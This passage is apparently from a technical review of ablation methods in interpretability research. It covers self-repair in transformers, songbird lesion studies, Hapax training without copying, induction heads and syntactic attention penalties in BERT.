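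$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ absent}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ present}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change. They prove that tests of one head at a time in the intact model can fail to tell a dormant backup from a head that does nothing. In both cases, removing the head has no effect.

The score ranked a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The score therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage.

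Removing the name movers while holding the documented backups at their normal outputs lowered the lead of "Mary" by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' outputs accounted for part of the repair. The method worked less well elsewhere. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the scores agreed in direction with measured repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

"Backup" and "counterweight" can describe the same head. The documented backups together contributed 0.57 before the removal and 1.68 after it, so they already helped in the intact model. Such heads can still be counterweights, because a counterweight needs only a negative slope. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups contributed more with each name mover removed, up to three. This is expected if the backups' response is fixed, but three steps are too few to test whether the relationship is linear.

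### Why self-repair is not learning

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, with fixed weights. Those weights determine how later components respond to the missing signal, so running the damaged model again does not improve it. During retraining, the missing component affects the loss, and the resulting weight updates can give a remaining component a function it never had.

Of the genetic cases, self-repair most resembles the loss of the protein RPL22 in mice. Losing RPL22 lifts an existing restraint on a related gene, much as deleting a signal removes an effect that was counteracting it.

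A small drop in performance after a test-time ablation can therefore mean that the part does little, that other parts already do the same job, or that later parts change their outputs to compensate for its absence. Holding the later parts at their normal outputs helps to identify the last case. Performance should then fall further if the later parts were compensating, as it did with the name movers, but stay high if other parts were already doing the same job, as with Singh's heads.

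### Songbirds and rats

Neuroscientists have compared temporary and permanent removal in animals, and the result makes large drops harder to interpret. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues studied Nif, a small region of the zebra finch brain that sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song.

The drug muscimol was used to silence Nif in five adult birds. Within about 20 minutes, their songs lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young birds. In five other birds, Nif was permanently destroyed. These birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were close to normal from the start. Practice cannot explain the recovery, because they had not sung in between.

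The explanation seems to be that the sudden loss of input disrupted HVC. Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped sharply and recovered over hours, but its normal pattern during song took a few days to return. The initial disruption was larger when they destroyed more of Nif. In a computer model, neurons that adjusted their own sensitivity after losing input could restore the sequence without practice, although other mechanisms could do the same.

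Rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, gave a similar result. Muscimol in the motor cortex ruined their performance, but rats tested several days after permanent damage to the area performed normally. One rat went through both procedures and showed both results.

Otchy and colleagues call a region "permissive" if other circuits need its activity in order to work, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour requires. Silencing Nif harmed the song, but Nif was only permissive for it. A component in a neural network could also be only permissive, since a large drop in performance after a test-time ablation may come from later parts of the network that cannot handle the unfamiliar input.

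Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the songbird result with self-repair because in both cases the measured effect includes how the rest of the system responds. But silencing Nif made its role in adult song look too large, while self-repair makes a component's role look too small.

Recovery after permanent damage is ambiguous as well. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals have only temporary difficulties after losing either area, but lasting ones after losing both. The remaining area apparently compensates for the lost one, whereas HVC seems to have readjusted with time alone. Animals may also relearn a behavior during a slow recovery. In *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, Torok and colleagues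 report that finch song took more than 70 days to recover from long-term disruption of HVC itself.

These birds had learned their songs with Nif in place, so permanently damaging it is closer to what Meyes and colleagues did to their image classifier than to training a network without a part. Otchy and colleagues cite evidence that young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation, and that rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task. Removing the region before learning would therefore give a third result, because a young animal may never acquire a skill that an adult can perform without the region. Singh's network showed the reverse in one respect, because it could learn the task without seven of its eight second-layer heads.

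### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, applies ablation during fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. The experimenter picks directions in the model's activations that seem to carry an unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn without them.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared switching off features during and after fine-tuning in small language models that learned to write insecure code from examples marked "DO NOT USE". He identified four features, or directions in the activations, that were more active when a model wrote such code. Setting them to zero while the finished model was writing did not help, and 88% of its outputs were still insecure. Setting them to zero during fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general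 coding ability.

Tian's genome networks showed the opposite pattern. Removing a part from the finished model did far more harm than training without it. Enkhbayar attributes the failure of the first intervention to redundant circuits that compensate during the forward pass. But if other circuits could produce insecure code without the four features, fine-tuning could in principle have strengthened those circuits instead, just as each of Singh's heads learned the task when the others were off. Perhaps the features made the behaviour much easier to learn, even though the finished model no longer needed them.

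The fine-tuning itself might also have removed the behaviour, whichever features were set to zero. Two control runs would help settle this, one with no features set to zero and one with four random features set to zero. If only the run with the original four features set to zero ended at 0%, those features would matter for learning the behaviour, even though setting them to zero afterwards had no effect.

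## Training a language model with less reason to copy

Singh's network had to copy a label from its input, so a copying circuit was bound to matter. Larger language models can also pick up tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. If tasks like this one depend on induction heads, a model whose training rarely rewards copying should do badly at them.

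### Why induction heads looked responsible

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The more a model benefits from context, the lower its loss at the 500th token should be relative to the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, then stayed roughly constant.

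Induction heads formed in the same period, and the models' predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing names that had already appeared but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The two developments could still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would let induction heads and other useful mechanisms form together.

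Their experiment with one extra trainable number per head addressed this. At each earlier token $j$, the modified head replaces the usual key $k_j$ with

$$k'_j = a\,k_j + (1-a)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $a$ between 0 and 1. When $a$ is small, the key at "Dursley" mostly describes the "Mrs" before it, so a later "Mrs" can find it within a single layer.

The improvement shifted with the induction heads, as Olsson and colleagues had predicted. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time. The researchers made this change only in models with one or two layers, and they consider the experiment weak evidence about large models.

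Their hypothesis also covers more than literal copying. They suggest that similar heads match tokens by meaning. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copied random text and also helped with translation or with sorting phrases into categories. An experiment that suppresses only literal copying therefore tests only part of the hypothesis.

### Dropping predictable repeats from the loss

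Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, removed the incentive to copy. They call their method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the loss ignores that position whenever

$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some earlier position } i < j.$$

For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears twice in a passage, the model's prediction of the second "Dursley" does not count towards the loss, but its prediction of the second "Mrs" usually does. The model can still read the tokens left out of the loss and use them to predict later ones.

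This rule also discourages copying. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the correct token is by definition one that has not yet followed the current token in that passage, so training rewards the model for lowering the probability of tokens that have.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion weights on the Pile for 20,000 steps, one normally and one with Hapax, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. To test copying, they gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether the models predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower in relative terms than the ordinary model's.

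The Hapax model was also worse at tasks that involve picking an answer out of the prompt. When the task was to give the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the Hapax model 19.1%. Of 28 tasks of this general kind, the Hapax model did significantly worse on 23 and significantly better on one.

Hapax also reduced the amount of training, since only 28 billion tokens counted towards the loss instead of 40 billion, and this could have explained the poor copying. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same share of positions masked at random. At that point it had 93.5% accuracy on random repetition, while the Hapax model had 13.3%. Its loss on held-out text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67 and well below the Hapax model's 3.76. The choice of which tokens to mask therefore mattered far more than the number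 masked.

Random masking is an imperfect control because Hapax masks repeats of common pairs such as "of the" as well as repeated names, so a larger share of the remaining training is on tokens that are hard to predict. This could change other skills regardless of its effect on copying. A closer control would mask tokens that are just as easy to predict but that an induction head could not have copied.

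Şahin and colleagues had first tried to remove induction heads directly. In a model with 160 million weights, they reset any head whose attention pattern came to resemble induction, and the model ended up with three times as many such heads as usual. They also penalised the attention pattern, but the models learned to copy in another way.

### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

The main test used 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital or giving the past tense of a verb. Each prompt contained five worked examples. All the models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were learning something from the prompt and not just recalling facts.

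On average, the ordinary model scored 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. But the examples sometimes contained the correct answer. The task of naming the instrument a musician plays, for instance, has only four possible answers. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran the test again with the correct answer kept out of the examples. The ordinary model's average fell to 15.1%, while the Hapax model's rose to 22.1%.

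| Type of task (number of tasks) | Ordinary, standard test | Hapax, standard test | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering from whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
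| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Between the standard test and the second test, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 0.0% on the instrument task and from 64.6% to 2.7% on sentiment labelling. Much of its success on the standard test had therefore come from repeating answers in the examples. The standard test alone would have suggested that the Hapax model had lost most of its ability to label sentiment, when much of the difference between the models came from the ordinary model's copying.

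Because the second test also penalises copying, Şahin and colleagues are too generous in taking it as evidence that the Hapax model is better at these tasks. If a task has only two possible answers, keeping the correct one out of the five examples means that they all show the wrong one. A model that tends to copy would then score below chance even if it understood the task. The standard test favours the ordinary model and the second test favours the Hapax model, so neither cleanly compares how well the models understand the tasks.

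Tasks involving translation, word forms and word meanings avoid this problem because their examples rarely contain the answer. Scores on these 12 tasks were almost identical under the two tests, and the Hapax model had the higher average in both groups. It gave the correct past tense 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model did better on some other tasks, such as writing a whole word in capitals, where it scored 78.2% to the Hapax model's 59.0% under both tests.

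So the Hapax model could still learn tasks from examples, but it showed no in-context learning by the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Its loss was higher at the 500th token than at the 50th, and the gap widened during training. This follows largely from the method, because later tokens are more often repeats, and training did not reward predicting repeats and somewhat discouraged it.

When Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that an induction head could not have copied, the Hapax model benefited from context slightly more than the ordinary model. The benefit on these tokens also grew gradually. This supports the claim that induction heads cause most of the early jump in the loss-based measure. If so, the jump is a poor guide to when a model learns tasks from examples. Şahin and colleagues cite work by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt that reached a similar conclusion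 about the measure.

### How complete was the suppression?

Hapax weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the token that induction would copy, compared with only one in the Hapax model. Among the ten heads in each model that attended most strongly to such tokens, six in the Hapax model and two in the ordinary model lowered the token's probability instead of raising it.

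The experiment is thus more like a partial knockdown than a knockout. The *egfl7* knockdowns in zebrafish were informative because they caused defects even though some of the protein remained. When a knockdown causes no defect, the remaining protein may have been enough. Similarly, the Hapax model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random repetition, and a few weak induction heads might be enough for the 34 tasks.

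Some of this remaining induction may be hard to prevent. Heads that attend to the previous token have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and induction heads can build on their output. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest induction score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads in the finished model. The model may therefore have a slight tendency towards induction before training, just as untrained transformers carry some information about position.

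A stricter version of Hapax also masked tokens when the earlier pair was merely similar, such as "National" with and without a space in front. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on random repetition by 89%. The model now did worse than the ordinary model on the 34 tasks, scoring 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. The exception was translation, where it scored 7.9% against the ordinary model's 4.3%.

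The decline may have occurred because the induction left by the milder version was useful, or because the stricter rule removed too much other training. Şahin and colleagues point out that the stricter rule masks many related words within one language but few translations of a word, which would explain why translation did not get worse. A high dose of morpholino raises the same problem, because a stronger effect on the target may also bring more damage elsewhere. Masking 52.5% of positions at random would at least show how much of the decline came from losing that much of the training signal.

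### Other seeds and a larger model

The main comparison used one seed per condition. The significance tests compare two models' answers to the same questions, so they do not account for variation between training runs.

Şahin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format. Eight heads in one ordinary model and nine in the other passed the 80% mark, compared with one and two in the Hapax models. With the answer kept out of the examples, accuracy in both kinds of model stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then rose. The jump in the ordinary models' loss-based score was over by about step 1,600, so forming induction heads early did not obviously make their accuracy rise sooner. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from the test that penalises copying.

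They also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights. On the standard test, the Hapax model scored 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. With the answer kept out, the Hapax model scored 30.3% and the ordinary model 18.4%. In-context learning therefore survived Hapax training in this pair as well as in the first. Whether Hapax improves it is less certain, especially since the method changes which kinds of words the model learns from.

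### What ordinary models use

These experiments are strong evidence that a language model can learn tasks from examples without first becoming good at copying. Ordinary models may still use induction heads for these tasks, because a Hapax model might perform them in another way.

There are signs of such a difference. Switching off the two strongest previous-token heads in the trained ordinary model brought its accuracy close to zero. In the Hapax model, accuracy fell more gradually as Şahin and colleagues switched off more of these heads, which suggests that its accuracy depended on a larger number of them. But the ordinary model's drop can't be attributed specifically to induction heads, since other parts of that model may also depend on information about the previous token.

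In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested finished models with 7 to 8 billion weights more directly. They distinguished token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. To find concept heads, they looked for heads that could raise the probability of a word's second token before the model had reached its first. If "waxwing" were split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", a concept head would make "ax" more likely before the model reached "w".

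The two kinds of head had different effects in Llama-2-7b, a model made by Meta:

| Heads switched off | Copying nonsense | Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Failed | Little affected | Little affected |
| Concept heads | Little affected | Worse | Little affected |

Either kind of head can copy English words, so removing one kind did little harm. When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. Two other models gave similar results, but the effects were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. This exception matters because the Hapax models used the Pythia design.

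Together, the two approaches make a better case than either does alone. Hapax shows that models can learn many of these tasks with much less literal copying, and the test-time ablations show that some ordinary models can perform related tasks without their strongest token-copying heads. Neither approach rules out a role for token copying in ordinary learning. Feucht and colleagues found that some concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had copied tokens well earlier in training, so concept heads may sometimes develop from token heads. The Hapax model's concept heads scored similarly to the ordinary model's, which suggests that concept heads can also develop without much token copying.

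The broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues may therefore be partly right. If a head that finds a related word and copies its meaning counts as an induction head, induction may still be important for translation. But they expected the same heads to copy both tokens and meanings, whereas Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the strongest token heads and the strongest concept heads.

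### Giving a model a copying component

The reverse experiment is to make copying easier. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component that can point to an earlier token and propose it as the next one. The probability of a token $v$ becomes

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v).$$

Here $p_{\text{usual}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction, and $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the share of the component's attention that falls on earlier occurrences of $v$. The network computes the weight $\lambda$ separately at each position, so it learns when to copy.

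The models had 1.7 billion weights and were tested on random sequences that repeat once. On sequences of 128 tokens, the models with the component had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. These counts include any head that put more than 30% of its attention, on average, on the token to be copied, so they are not comparable with the Hapax counts, which used a threshold of 80%.

The models with fewer induction heads copied better. With full attention, the model with the component predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary model got worse as the sequences grew. At 2,048 tokens, half the length it had trained on, the ordinary model's loss was 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats it would get by giving every token the same probability.

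Godey and Artzi conclude that the component takes over copying from the induction heads. It also works much like an induction head. To find "Dursley" after a new "Mrs", its key at the earlier "Dursley" must contain information about the preceding "Mrs". The count of induction heads excludes the component, so these models may do as much induction as ordinary ones, with more of it in one place. Hapax models also had fewer induction heads than ordinary models, but they copied worse, so the number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies.

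The component also changes how the rest of the network learns. In models with 135 million weights, it lowered the loss by 0.031 nats. When Godey and Artzi blocked the training signal that passes from the component's pointing mechanism to the rest of the network, the reduction was only 0.008 nats, so most of the benefit came from that signal. Fewer induction heads might form because the component already does the copying, or because the signal leads the network to learn differently. Counting the induction heads in the version with the blocked signal would help distinguish these explanations, and switching off the component in a finished model would show how much copying the remaining heads can do.

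## Penalising a visible structure during training: syntactic attention in BERT

When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, their models learned to copy in another way. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) penalised a different pattern, in which attention heads link grammatically related words. Their models became worse at grammar, and the researchers concluded that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. There is good evidence of some connection between the two, but the penalty also discouraged other kinds of attention, and the models may have needed one of those instead.

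### Heads that follow grammar

BERT is a masked language model, which means it learns by predicting the 15% of tokens that are hidden in each training passage. If "nests" is hidden in "the bird builds ugly nests", the most useful clues are "builds", which takes an object, and "ugly", which modifies a noun.

Linguists record such links in a dependency parse, which joins each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. Here "ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" depends on "builds". Kevin Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that some heads in a trained BERT specialise in one type of link. For example, one head might connect adjectives to nouns and another might connect verbs to objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

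The experimenters measured syntactic attention with an attachment score. For each word, a head's predicted parent is the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. The experimenters picked the most accurate head for each type of grammatical relation, and the attachment score is the share of parents that these heads predict correctly.

They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.50.

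Elena Voita and colleagues had already shown that removing specialised heads from a trained model does more damage than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues considered this weak evidence, because a structure might form early in training, lose its purpose, and remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still causes harm. They call such a structure vestigial.

Chen and colleagues therefore tracked BERT throughout training, with three seeds. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this fall the attachment score jumped and then levelled off, and soon afterwards the BLiMP score jumped too. Both jumps remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring, which can produce artificial jumps in accuracy, with continuous measures such as the amount of attention on the correct word.

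One would expect this order if the structure made the grammatical ability possible, but also if some third development led to both, with the ability appearing shortly after the structure.

### The penalty

To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}.$$

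$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting masked words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$. The maximum is over every head in every layer. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure by penalising attention between grammatically related words, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it by rewarding that attention.

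Suppose the largest attention weight from "nests" to "ugly" in any head is 0.7, and the largest from "ugly" to "nests" is 0.2. Then $\gamma$ is 0.9, and with $\lambda = 0.001$, the value used for suppression, this pair adds 0.0009 to the loss. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical links.

The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the experimenters fine-tuned each model before testing it.

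| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With the structure suppressed throughout, the models never showed the jump in BLiMP scores. Two comparisons in the table indicate that their weakness was fairly specific to grammar. First, the models with the structure promoted had a much higher loss than the suppressed ones, but their grammar scores were as good as those of ordinary models. Second, after 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had about the same loss as ordinary models after 100,000 (1.76 and 1.77) and almost the same GLUE score, but a BLiMP score of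 0.62 against 0.74. The suppressed models were therefore not just at an earlier stage of ordinary training, although the standard error of 0.05 on the 0.62 leaves the size of their weakness in grammar uncertain.

### An earlier strategy, and the timing of the penalty

The suppressed models also improved abruptly, but at about 6,000 steps, well before the ordinary models' loss fell steeply. For a while they had a lower loss than either the ordinary models or the models trained to promote the structure. Chen and colleagues infer that the suppressed models were learning an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention.

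To find out what it was, the experimenters hid one word in short stretches of text and varied their length. The suppressed models improved on the longest stretches first and on shorter ones later, while ordinary models seemed to improve on all lengths at once. The suppressed models also paid less attention to the words nearest the blank. They may therefore have relied more on the general topic of a passage and less on nearby words. The contrast in timing is less certain because the experimenters saved checkpoints less often in the later period when ordinary models improved, so they could have missed a similar sequence.

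If the two strategies compete, briefly delaying syntactic attention might give the other strategy a useful start. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the penalty partway through training, at different points in different runs. Removing it after 3,000 steps gave the best result. Syntactic attention then formed earlier and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77.

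This gain is small, and they had chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at that same point in training. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the benefit. The difference had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

The longer the penalty lasted, the later and more weakly the structure formed, and with a long enough penalty the attachment score no longer jumped at all. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was emerging. Ending it later did less damage, even though the structure did not recover.

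Such results suggest a critical period, a stage of training after which a network can no longer easily learn something it missed. Alessandro Achille and colleagues had described critical periods in neural networks in 2018, after finding that networks trained on distorted data early on could not easily make up for it later. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they found one. In their main text, they write that the onset of the alternative strategy seems to end a critical period for syntactic attention, but in an appendix they write that the term does not apply because the structure returns as soon as the penalty stops. The appendix is right about short suppression, while the main text's claim is plausible for long suppression. But among the runs with a temporary penalty, they report scores at 300,000 steps only for the 3,000-step version, so the models released from the penalty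 late might still have caught up.

The learning rate might also explain the bad result at around 6,000 steps. It rose gradually over the first 10,000 steps of training (the warm-up), so it was twice as high when a penalty ended at 6,000 steps as when one ended at 3,000. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that a network is easily damaged during an abrupt change. Repeating the runs with a shorter or longer warm-up would show whether the worst time to end the penalty depends on the learning rate or on when the alternative strategy emerges.

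### Is the structure necessary?

Biderman and colleagues cite this work as having confirmed that the structure leads to grammatical ability. The best evidence for that is that when Chen and colleagues changed when the structure formed, by suppressing it for different periods, the jump in grammar scores shifted too and still came after the structure formed. Olsson and colleagues used the same kind of argument when they made induction heads form earlier.

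But the penalty also affects attention that isn't specific to grammar. Grammatically related words are often adjacent, like "ugly" and "nests", so a head that always attends to the next or previous word incurs the penalty on many pairs, whatever its function. The suppressed models did pay less attention to nearby words, and this general loss of local attention may explain their poor performance on BLiMP, regardless of any specialisation in grammatical links.

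Shifting the onset does not rule this out, because ending the penalty restores every kind of attention it had suppressed. Putting *Myf5* back into the mice that lacked muscle would have been uninformative for a similar reason.

Chen and colleagues concede that the cause might be something closely associated with syntactic attention structure rather than exactly that structure, but they argue that targeting grammatical links directly keeps the overlap small. A further control could measure the overlap by penalising attention between unrelated words, matching each grammatically related pair with an unrelated pair the same distance apart. Local attention would be the better explanation if BLiMP scores fell just as far, whereas the case for grammatical links would be much stronger if they barely fell.

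The word "necessary" is also too strong for the scores. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 0.67 and the ordinary models 0.74, where guessing would score 0.50. The suppressed models therefore kept 0.17 of the ordinary models' 0.24 advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. Under the penalty, however, the models did not reach the ordinary models' score within 300,000 steps.

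A result from ordinary training seems to conflict with this. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the attachment score and either the loss or the BLiMP score across the 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained with different seeds. They report $R^2$ values of −2,821 and −317, which cannot come from an ordinary fitted line, because its $R^2$ lies between 0 and 1 on the data used for the fit. Their scatter plots are more useful than these values and show no visible trend.

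The lack of correlation is compatible with the penalty result. All the BERT runs that Chen and colleagues could follow through training developed the structure, so comparing seeds only compares models with somewhat more or less of it. If grammar needs only a certain amount, further increases won't help, as on the plateau in the worm vulva. There is a hint of this in the models trained to promote the structure, whose grammar scores jumped before their attachment scores had stopped rising. The lack of correlation does make the attachment score less useful for measuring how good a finished model's grammar is.

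### The same penalty and human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the penalty on models that predict the next token. They studied how well language models account for human reading. People read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, so psychologists compare reading times with a model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to a word. Aoyama and Wilcox measured how much adding surprisal improved predictions of reading times that already used each word's length and frequency.

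As a model trains, this fit to human reading first improves and then often gets worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler had found that the fit peaked after about 2 billion tokens in Pythia models. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the timing of the peak was tied to the formation of specialised heads rather than to the amount of text. In their small GPT-2 models these heads formed much earlier, at around 64 million tokens in one version, and the peak also came earlier in three of four collections of reading times.

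They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on either syntactic attention or copying. To penalise copying, they fed the model repeating random sequences and penalised attention to the token that an induction head would copy. This removed almost all of the induction pattern and reduced how much the models benefited from earlier context.

The syntactic penalty lowered BLiMP scores here as well. After the point at which the structure would normally have formed, the ordinary model scored highest, followed by the model with $\lambda = 0.001$ and then the one with $\lambda = 0.01$. This extends the finding to a different kind of model and shows that a stronger penalty has a larger effect. However, it doesn't help distinguish grammatical attention from local attention, because the penalty is essentially the same as before.

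By the end of training, the models with suppressed syntactic attention tended to fit human reading better than the ordinary model. The effect was clearest on the Natural Stories collection, where the fit declined for the ordinary model, levelled off under the weaker penalty and kept improving under the stronger one. The copying penalty had mixed effects and made the fit worse on one collection at both strengths.

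Test-time ablations of single heads gave no clear answer. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time in five models, each at five checkpoints from around the time when the specialised heads form, and tested whether removing the more specialised heads improved the fit more. None of the 200 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the correlations generally ran in opposite directions in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. They conclude that the specialised heads do not worsen the fit directly. On their account, the period in which these heads form changes what the model learns afterwards, and this later learning makes it less like a human reader.

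That is possible, but removing one head at a time can miss a joint effect, as it did in Singh's network. There is also a simpler explanation for the penalty's benefit. An ordinary model's fit declines as its predictions improve, so anything that limits that improvement might leave the fit closer to its peak. Comparing penalised and ordinary models at the same loss would test this, as it did for grammar in BERT.

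One-layer models also peaked and then declined, although they cannot form induction heads. A model with no attention did not decline. Attention may therefore matter, but the decline does not require induction heads.

### Neurons that respond to one class

The opposite outcome had already occurred in networks that classify images. Some neurons in these networks are class-selective, meaning they respond much more to one kind of object than to others. A neuron that responds mainly to pictures of cats looks like part of the mechanism for recognising cats. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked whether networks need to learn such neurons. Leavitt later took part in the BERT study.

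Their selectivity index compares a neuron's average response to its favourite class with its average response to the rest:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A neuron with an average response of 0.8 to cats and 0.2 to everything else has an index of 0.6. An index of 1 means the neuron responds to only one class, and 0 means it responds equally to all classes. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the network, leaving out the final layer because it has to be selective to classify inputs. They multiplied the average by a constant $\alpha$ and subtracted the result from the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity. This is the opposite of Chen and colleagues' sign convention.

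They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. On another image set, CIFAR10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network on both image sets.

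A network might have kept its selectivity in a form that the index doesn't measure. For example, a weighted combination of neurons might respond mainly to cats even if no single neuron does. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations they could find, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in these too. The equivalent check in BERT would be to train a probe to recover grammatical links from the suppressed models' activations. The attachment score is calculated for one head at a time, so it could miss grammatical information that passed from one word to another through a third.

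These networks classified images well without many class-selective neurons, but ordinary networks may still use theirs. In earlier work that Leavitt and Morcos describe, Bolei Zhou and colleagues removed selective neurons from trained networks and found that accuracy fell on particular classes, though gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. As with the two routes in the animal-photograph example, a trained network can depend on neurons that it could have learned to work without.

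To investigate why training produces neurons that do not help, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity during the training of a larger network, ResNet-50. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first pass through the data. It then fell quickly in the middle of the network over the next three to five passes, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

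On this basis, Biderman and colleagues describe selective neurons as "a vestigial remnant of early training". That description fits the middle layers, where later training removes much of the selectivity that early training created, but it fits the last group less well because selectivity there does not decline.

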